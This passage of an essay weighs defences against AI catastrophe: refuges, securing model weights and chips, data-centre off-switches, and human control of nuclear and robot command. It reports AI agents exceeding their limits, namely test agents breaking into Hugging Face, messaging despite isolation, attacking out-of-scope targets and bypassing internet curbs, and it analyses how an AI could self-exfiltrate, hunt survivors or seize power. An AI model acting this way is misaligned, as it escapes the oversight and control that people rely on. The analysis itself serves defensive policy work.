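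Whole countries could also serve as refuges. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark*, Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. Newswise describes a ranking on 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security, which put Japan and Cuba behind the same three. Boyd and Wilson had not examined how quickly each country could close its borders, which would decide whether it kept out a fast-spreading pathogen.

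Remoteness may matter less than that speed. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) reports a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that both Western Australia and China worked as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, although China has 1.4 billion people and land borders with fourteen countries. An island or a province has farms, hospitals and factories that no bunker could match, but it stays a refuge only while its government can control movement across its borders, and an AI that had captured the government could open them.

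### Submarines and purpose-built shelters

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) proposes converting missile submarines into refuges. A submarine can make its own oxygen and fresh water, seawater cools its reactor, and it is built to hide. The American Ohio class carries a crew of 155 and 24 missiles weighing 59 tons each. Removing the missiles would free 1,416 tons for supplies, which would last the crew five years at 5 kilograms per person per day.

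Five years is also about the longest that Turchin and Green think a submarine could go without an overhaul in port. Military patrols last months rather than years, so nobody has tested a stay that long. Their cheapest proposal is to put more women, seeds, books and survival equipment aboard existing military submarines, for $1 million to $100 million. They call the figures for all their designs preliminary.

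| Proposal | People | Time it could last alone | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | $100 million–$1 billion |
| One new submarine refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| Ten new submarine refuges | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| The same ten, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |
| One very large "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion–$100 billion |

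A place on a single new submarine would cost $4 million to $10 million. A place on the fleet of ten would cost $20 million to $50 million, although buying in bulk usually lowers the unit price. Turchin and Green themselves doubt that the later stages are worth the money, since they would take decades to build and could be obsolete before they were ready.

Projects on land have become cheaper as their aims have narrowed. *Fønix: Bioweapons shelter project launch* (Horn 2022) announced a project to create "the ultimate refuge", focused especially on engineered pandemics, and suggested that a refuge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. People who work on refuges now concentrate on shelters against mirror bacteria. One design is a plastic bubble supplied with pressurised air through several filters in series. The hope is that its materials will cost less than $10,000 per person for a year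 of protection, or less than $30 million for 3,000 people. Food, staff and a building to hold the bubbles would cost extra, and the shelter would protect people for one year, much less than Baum and colleagues had in mind.

### How many survivors are enough

Genetic evidence suggests that groups of around 70 people colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Ecologists often use a "50/500 rule", under which a population needs at least 50 breeding members to get through a bottleneck without severe inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long run. Children and old people don't count towards these numbers, so the total population must be larger. Vermeer's threshold of a few thousand leaves a margin for accidents. The crew of an Ohio-class submarine would meet the lower standard only with many more women than it has now. In 2016 the US Navy selected 50 women for the whole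 class.

A small group of survivors would face economic problems as well as genetic ones. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that 100 people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Hanson would therefore populate a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and supply the tools they use. Even if their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, which would be fast for people living that way, 100 founders would take about 1,800 years to reach today's world population.

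If a pathogen reached 99.99 percent of humanity and killed everyone it reached, 820,000 of 8.2 billion people would survive. The table shows what a refuge of 3,000 people adds in this case and in three worse ones.

| Share of people killed outside | Survivors outside | Total with the refuge | Refuge's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 823,000 | 0.4% |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 85,000 | 3.5% |
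| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 11,200 | 27% |
| 99.99999% | 820 | 3,820 | 79% |

In the first row, the refuge adds almost nothing to the number of survivors. Its other benefits depend on where the 820,000 are. If distance saved them, they live in whole communities that cut themselves off in time and have fields, tools and people in charge, so they hardly need the refuge. If an inherited resistance saved them, they are scattered roughly at random. A city of a million would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. Many of these people would die alone of ordinary causes, so an organised group with seeds, medicines and a radio could make a large difference by drawing them together. The group would risk infection, because resistant survivors might still carry the disease.

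The refuge lifts the total from below Vermeer's threshold to above it only in the last row. An epidemic seems unlikely to get that far by itself. Beckstead thinks infecting the most isolated peoples would take a special effort, such as flying over them with crop-dusters or designing a pathogen that animals carry. An attacker willing to do this would also have a reason to look for refuges.

### A single strike or a lasting enemy

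Beckstead thinks refuges cannot help against runaway AI or an alien invasion, because either would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green agree about a malicious superintelligence, but they also describe an AI attack that a submarine crew could outlast. In this attack, a computer virus turns cars, household robots and military drones against people. The machines would stop once their energy and manufacturing ran out, and the crew could wait in deep, remote water until then.

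The same reasoning applies to more capable systems. An AI that makes a direct lethal strike before it can maintain itself kills the people who keep its servers running. It might have months of electricity left, or a few years if it controlled solar panels and robots capable of simple repairs. Survivors who stayed hidden for longer than that would outlast it. Refuges would also work against an AI that attacked once, for instance to stop people from shutting it down, and then ignored the few survivors. RAND's view that isolated communities are the main obstacle to extermination by pathogen is most plausible in these cases.

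An AI that could still act after a catastrophe could search for survivors. A thousand long-range drones, each photographing a strip one kilometre wide at 100 kilometres an hour for ten hours a day, would cover all the land on Earth in about five months. Forest, cloud and roofs would hide many people from a single pass, but fields, smoke and heat would reveal them over repeated ones. Bunkers are harder to see from the air, but they leave a trail of contracts, deliveries and former employees. During the Cold War, the American government built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, and a journalist exposed it in 1992. An AI with access to government and company files could find such a bunker much more easily. Submarines at sea are probably the hardest to find, since light and most radio waves do not travel far through water, but they have to surface eventually.

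An AI searching for refuges could take as long as it needed. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. It would not have to find the refuges, because the potent greenhouse gases in RAND's third scenario would outlast both the food on a converted submarine and the submarine's hull. Deep water would stay cool enough to protect a crew from temporary extreme heat, but if the heat were permanent, the crew would have nowhere to land.

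Refuges help even less against disempowerment. If an AI ruled the surface, a refuge that worked perfectly would keep its occupants alive and beyond the AI's reach, but everyone else would have lost control of the future, and a few thousand people in hiding would have no means of taking it back. The Dutch government in exile in London could return home in 1945 because its allies had armies, but after a worldwide takeover a refuge would have no allies outside.

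### Whether refuges could deter an attack

Even a refuge that an AI could find would make extermination take more time and resources. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of destroying each refuge, independently of the others, at least one out of ten would survive 65 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single refuge. But if 3,000 people were split evenly among ten refuges, each would hold only 300, which is too few under the 500 rule. The chance that two or more would survive, and so might be able to join up, is only 26 percent. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because one stolen list of suppliers could expose all ten. The refuges would be closer to independent if different governments built them in different ways and didn't share records.

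The prospect of leaving survivors might deter an AI from attacking at all. RAND's Cold War *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* made a similar argument about human enemies, holding that effective shelters might help the United States carry out a broad strategy of deterrence as well as save lives. RAND's *Passive Defenses in Major War* (2025) applies the idea to modern conflicts, where protective measures can affect what an adversary expects an attack to achieve. Both reports concern states, which have cities and armies to lose, so the comparison with AI is loose. Deterrence also requires the attacker to know that the refuges exist, so governments would have to publicise the programme while hiding the locations, as they already do with missile submarines.

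Whether refuges would deter an AI from attacking depends on why it wants people dead. If it wants to remove everyone who could switch it off, a few thousand people in hiding would be no immediate obstacle, and it could deal with them later or never. They would deter it only if it believed they might one day rebuild and threaten it, but then it would also have a strong reason to hunt them down after attacking. Refuges would deter best when the AI was unsure it could keep running long enough to finish the search.

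A hidden refuge for 3,000 people would do little to help a country resist an AI that threatens mass killing, because the millions outside it would still have nowhere to go. Switzerland has a shelter place for nearly every resident, so it might hold out longer against a nuclear threat, at least until its food ran low.

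## Securing AI models and the chips they run on

A refuge helps only after an AI has attacked, but guarding models and chips could stop an AI much earlier, while it still runs on machines that people own and can switch off. To hold power for decades, an AI has to escape from those machines or gain physical control of them. Otherwise a few people with access to the electricity supply could quickly shut it down.

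Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them, knows the model's basic design and controls enough suitable chips can run a copy. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. Running a stolen copy costs far less. If the weights take up two terabytes, 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold them.

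A copy of an AI model running on 25 chips could write emails, hire people or break into other computers. Governing the world would require a vast number of copies running in large data centres, which are hard to hide and can each draw as much electricity as a town.

### RAND's five security levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from guessing passwords, which takes little skill, to bribing staff, picking up the faint signals that computers give off and armed break-ins, which take more. The team estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

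| Level | Attackers that the system should probably withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor logins, records of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
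| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. One gap can undo the rest of a lab's security, so a lab with excellent network security can still lose its weights if someone leaves a copy on a poorly guarded server. In 2024 the team judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously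 hinder the best-resourced states.

RAND designed the scale with human thieves in mind. A model trying to copy itself resembles the disloyal employees SL3 is meant to stop, because it already has legitimate access to some of the company's systems. But a model might also have a state's hacking skills, which few employees do. A lab at SL3 could therefore still fail to stop its own model from copying itself.

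### Limiting what can leave a data centre

An AI can do harm with a short message, but it has to move terabytes to copy itself. Hardware that limits outgoing data would therefore slow down even a very clever thief. The RAND experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

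The more people use the model, the higher the limit has to be, because it must leave room for their traffic. The table shows how long a thief would need to leak two terabytes if each user receives 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes per token.

| Users at any moment | Legitimate traffic per second | Time to leak the weights using all of that capacity | Time using 1 percent of it |
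|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers | 400 kilobytes | 58 days | 16 years |
| 1 million customers | 400 megabytes | 83 minutes | 6 days |

So a limit could protect an internal research model well but a popular commercial service hardly at all. A thief could also round the weights to fewer digits, which would lower the model's quality somewhat but shrink the file several-fold and shorten all these times in proportion.

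The most detailed plan for such a protected internal model comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI labs, data-centre companies and government. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. It is meant for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model would be valuable mainly for its use inside the company. The lab should be able to withstand attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

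Under the draft, the lab's development network would be air-gapped, or physically separated from outside networks. Inside it, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave would occupy a single facility with a physical limit on outgoing data, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices. These restrictions might rule out training one model across several distant sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem. Only code that had passed tests and been cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. AI models would run research experiments outside the enclaves.

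The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures designed specifically for one. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states largely work against such a model too. Their argument is convincing for the air gap and the data limit, which don't depend on who the thief is. It is less convincing for the signed code, because in an automated lab AI would write much of the code and might also review it. Today's chips also leave gaps. They can't stop an attacker from combining several approved operations to leak data, and some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor.

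### What developers have reached and what they think necessary

AI companies seldom say which security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force could give only a personal estimate, and said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. A lab that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including measures against the theft of weights. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving those protections. It also describes when developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", such as when AI could replace the few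 specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or when it could automate the work of large research teams.

However, the policy presents SL4 as a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. An earlier version promised to pause development if the company couldn't put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped that promise in the 2026 rewrite without lowering its existing protections. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. This argument has some force, but the policy leaves the company free to build models that, by its own account, call for SL4 before it has SL4. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had chosen two projects on unconventional security methods by 2 April 2026, and both are under way.

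The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, doubts that competition will ever produce enough security. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and if it spends heavily on protection, it may fall behind rivals that don't. IFP proposes a government effort lasting two to three years. In the final stage, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, the government would build full-scale SL5 data centres that it would own and run with private partners. IFP argues that no existing facility could make full use of a leading model while defending it against the most capable states.

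Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on buildings, chip features and staff vetting because these take years to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present path, AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, though security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that existing standards don't cover AI-specific assets such as weights, so operators have to improvise.

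*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it is not sensible to aim for security against the most capable states. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Security against the most capable states, they argue, would mean removing these researchers, which would drive talent abroad, and moving the remaining staff to an isolated site.

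Their objection is mostly about people, so much of it doesn't apply if the thief is the model itself. Security clearances do nothing to contain a model, but an air gap and a data limit do a great deal. Neither requires a company to dismiss anybody, although both would slow research down. Governments and companies could therefore adopt the parts of SL5 that matter most against a rogue AI without adopting all of it.

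In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would improve AI security most. A national strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold the weights eighth. Studying how a model might attack the systems that host it was not in the top ten for importance but ranked fifth for value for money. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and, as they disclose, could profit from several of the recommendations.

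### OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, as it later reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated separately and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

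Learning how a test is scored is far from seeking power. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and a more hostile system could do a great deal in that time. A model can also mount such an attack without stealing its own weights, and an intrusion needs so little traffic that a limit meant to stop terabytes of data from leaving wouldn't block it. To prevent intrusions, a company has to control which outside systems its models can reach.

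OpenAI was developing a more capable model, Astra, at the same time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the hacking threshold that calls for its strictest safeguards. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI confined work on Astra to test environments with restricted network access and paused activities outside them. SecurityBrief Asia also lists extra monitoring and stronger encryption of the weights among the new controls.

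OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

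It is still unclear how far anyone can rely on such a model to stay within its assigned task. In OpenAI's tests, Astra stayed within its task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after decoy targets in 56 percent of comparable runs. But in later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards off attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

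In late September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping most training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access. OpenAI could still stop its own systems, but each time it did so after an agent had already exceeded its limits.

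### Tracking chips and building checks into them

If a model's weights leak, the copy still needs chips to run on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips with the register, helped by cameras that reveal tampering, and would look for undeclared sites in satellite images. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped any chips they declared obsolete.

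The second half of their plan builds checks into the chips, mostly through firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. A chip could estimate its location by exchanging signals with landmarks at known positions. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a landmark within two milliseconds of the landmark's signal must be within 300 kilometres of it. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the chip seem closer than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

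Chips could also require a fresh cryptographic permission at regular intervals and stop working without it. They could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster. Nvidia's H100 already has confidential computing, which provides some of the groundwork. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that firmware would be perfectly secure, and they want it to supplement export controls.

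Their plan is only a proposal, but American export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, called for exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might adopt similar tracking out of self-interest, just as the United States and Russia both benefited from securing Soviet nuclear material.

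The plan is meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and it works less well against an AI. An AI with stolen money could rent chips under a false name, and the register would still list their correct location. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities. Requiring chips to have regularly renewed permission to run would help more than location checks, because an authority could refuse renewal wherever the chips were. But whoever controlled that authority could switch off everyone else's chips, which would be a powerful tool for a takeover.

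Tracking chips also does more to limit how many copies of an AI can run than to prevent its escape. If a register covered a million chips and lost track of 1 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could hold 400 copies of the two-terabyte model. That many copies could do serious damage, but they could hardly govern a country. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips determine how capable an AI is, citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its test scores. This applies to training, which a stolen model has already been through. A shortage of chips limits how many copies can run and how fast they work, but it doesn't make any of them less clever.

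### Cutting the power to a data centre

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is best known for predicting that rival states will deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. States could use cyberattacks on data centres and their power or cooling systems or, in the last resort, physical attacks. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians. It also suggests that states could agree on joint off-switches.

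In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that constant readiness to attack would make war more likely. He would rather each side hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that the other could not hope to disable it.

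Even if he is right about the danger of war, his remedy of dispersing and hardening data centres would make them harder for anyone to shut down, including their own government if an AI had taken control of them. Thiergart and colleagues face the same tension on a smaller scale, because their draft aims to keep a lab's critical assets available as well as secret. The thick walls, guards and backup power that protect against saboteurs could also hinder people trying to stop the model.

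The owner of a site could shut it down without missiles. A working off-switch would need breakers that staff can open by hand and no computer can close again, and people with clear authority to use them. It would also have to cut the backup supply. Batteries in a data centre usually last minutes, but diesel generators can run for as long as fuel arrives. A site drawing 100 megawatts would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, about 20 tanker lorries' worth. If people blocked the lorries, an AI that controlled only the site's computers would run out of fuel. A site with its own gas turbines would depend on a pipeline, which people could close at a valve. An AI that also controlled guards, robots or the local grid would be much harder to cut off.

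An off switch is less useful if an AI has already gained influence or spread before anyone tries to use it. The AI could persuade staff that an alarm was false, or threaten governments so that they are afraid to act. If it has copied itself to other sites, cutting the power to one will not stop it, and people would have to attempt a worldwide shutdown, which is much harder. Data limits and air gaps make a local switch more useful because they keep the model in the building that the switch controls.

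### When an AI doesn't need to escape

All these measures act before an AI has built up much power, so they hinder both disempowerment and extermination. A model that cannot leave its data centre has trouble gaining the factories, robots or weapons that either outcome requires, but containment works only if people want the model contained.

*Superintelligence Strategy* quotes Rich Sutton, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. Some engineers may agree, and one of them might release a model on principle. Rules that require two people for sensitive operations would protect against this only if the second person disagreed with Sutton's view.

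A larger group would find the AI useful. The gradual delegation that Sienicki and Sienicki describe could happen even if the model's weights never left an enclave and all its chips were in the register. SL5 security would even protect such an AI from its opponents. The obstacles to this kind of disempowerment are institutional, such as rules that a human must authorise dangerous acts.

Weight security also has no value once a model is publicly available, as RAND notes. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing one, since terrorists could use it and nobody could take it back. Chip controls would still limit how many copies of a published model a rogue AI could run, though they would not affect chips that legitimate users already had.

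Others could also build a comparable model themselves. A later RAND report extends the security levels to the methods behind AI progress, which are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Securing weights may therefore only provide time until somebody less careful trains an equally capable model.

Chip controls are weakest against a direct attack with a lethal pathogen. An AI that meant to rule would need chips for decades, but one that wanted only to release a pathogen might need to run just a few copies of itself for a few months. Any chip register could easily miss twenty-five chips. An air gap could stop such an AI from contacting a laboratory if it was still inside its developer's network. Turning off the data centre after the release would not slow the pathogen's spread.

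## Keeping military and political command in many human hands

On 19 August 1991 the head of the KGB and the Soviet ministers of defence and the interior helped lead a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they held at his holiday home in Crimea. Formally, they commanded almost every armed person in the Soviet Union. But Boris Yeltsin held a separate office as the elected president of the Russian republic, and he called on people to resist, speaking from the parliament building in Moscow. Some army units sided with him, and the KGB's special forces did not storm the building. The coup collapsed within three days.

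Even if an AI got past the safeguards on models and chips, any centre of command that it failed to defeat, deceive or capture might reverse its takeover. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, most of which answer to a city, a county or a state. If an AI had an independent 80 percent chance of capturing each of ten centres, it would have only about an 11 percent chance of capturing them all.

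A surviving centre helps only if it can fight or give warning. A county sheriff couldn't fight an army under an AI's control, but he could tell other sheriffs what had happened while they still had time to act. An AI would probably send forged warnings to hide the true one, so the centres need a way to verify each other's messages.

### Two-person rules and locks on nuclear weapons

American forces don't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to send the same command. Many American weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep them from arming until someone enters a code that the crew does not hold.

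These rules work well against a thief, a disloyal officer, or an AI that has talked one officer into helping it. They do much less against a false order from the top. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the officers who receive the order check only that it is authentic. An AI that deceived the president into ordering a strike, or convincingly forged the order, would have the whole chain of command helping to carry it out. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war.

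Coded locks also give power to whoever holds the codes. Britain chose not to depend on them for its missile submarines, which can fire without a code from ashore in case an enemy destroys the government first. Each commander carries a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister. An AI that captured London could not lock these crews out of their weapons, but nothing physically stops a crew from launching without authority.

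People in the chain of command are also useful because they can doubt a machine's output. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a false alarm.

### What governments have promised since 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). China had never made this statement before (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). The Chinese government's summary made the same point, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow (BusinessLIVE, *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree*, 2024). The one-sentence statement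 doesn't define control or mention the warning systems and analysis that shape a leader's decision.

A year later the two countries could have supported a more formal measure, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until states have eliminated the weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents in the committee vote. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

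The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a government wants to let a machine launch its missiles. But the resolution asked for little. It called for human control and encouraged states to study the dangers together, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of those dangers is that false or corrupted data could "poison" a nuclear decision system and lead to a hasty launch.

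Talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 also ended without consensus. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many participants said humans must make nuclear decisions, but that Russia's representative opposed any binding measure. States are more willing to discuss limits on autonomous weapons in general. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to support work towards an international instrument on them (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

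Donald Trump and Xi went further than the Lima statement, at least in words, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). This covers far more than nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

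On the same day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals wholly under human control. None of the nine nuclear powers attended (ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026)).

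Even a binding promise to keep humans involved could mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has no independent grounds for refusing. Petrov had such grounds because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the satellite system didn't take into account.

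### Police, drones and robots

An AI that commanded armed machines directly would not need the agreement of any human soldiers, such as the special forces who held back in Moscow in 1991. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from acting for an AI adversary. It counts self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots, which together far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff.

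Their worst case is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones and vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while self-driving cars block the roads and autonomous locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Repairing the damage might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the workers who knew how. An AI able to do this repeatedly could coerce a government with threats, without capturing any of its officials.

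Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid, with safe design at the base, security above it, and laws at the top. Several of the rules they suggest would make it harder to seize a whole fleet at once.

- Robots would run on narrow AI built for steering and for their particular task. A general AI could not write or download control software for them without direct human authorisation.
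- They would ignore wireless signals except from authorised controllers, and would take software updates only when parked and plugged into an authorised charging station.
- Each would have a receiver for emergency shutdown. A failing drone would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to wait for repair.
- Designers would leave out any strength, speed, sensors or computing power that the job didn't require. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

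The paper also proposes banning armed, generally capable robots from all civilian use, and keeping even simple ones out of places such as military command centres. It acknowledges that almost every restriction has an economic cost, that rogue builders would ignore bans, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

The wired-update rule stops a hijacker from sending commands over the air, but it doesn't stop a malicious update from the manufacturer, which every robot would receive at its next charge. If a fleet of a million robots updated evenly over 30 days, and the first infected ones misbehaved within two days, the update would have reached about 67,000 of them. An update that stayed dormant for a month would reach them all. The emergency channel has a similar weakness, because whoever controls it can stop every robot in the country, including those defending it.

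Local control would reduce both dangers. A city's police force could hold the keys to its own drones, decide when to install an update, and fly them even if the national network failed. An AI would then have to compromise many forces one at a time. But a small police department can't examine software the way a manufacturer or a national agency can, so it would help to require separate approval from the maker, an outside tester and the local owner.

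Military planning in the United States is partly moving towards central control. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so control over drones can mean control over much of an army's firepower. The command will not exist for about another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component. The components would preserve some independence if they chose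 their own software and held their own keys, but not if they only distributed a common product.

### RAND's safeguards against a superintelligent agent

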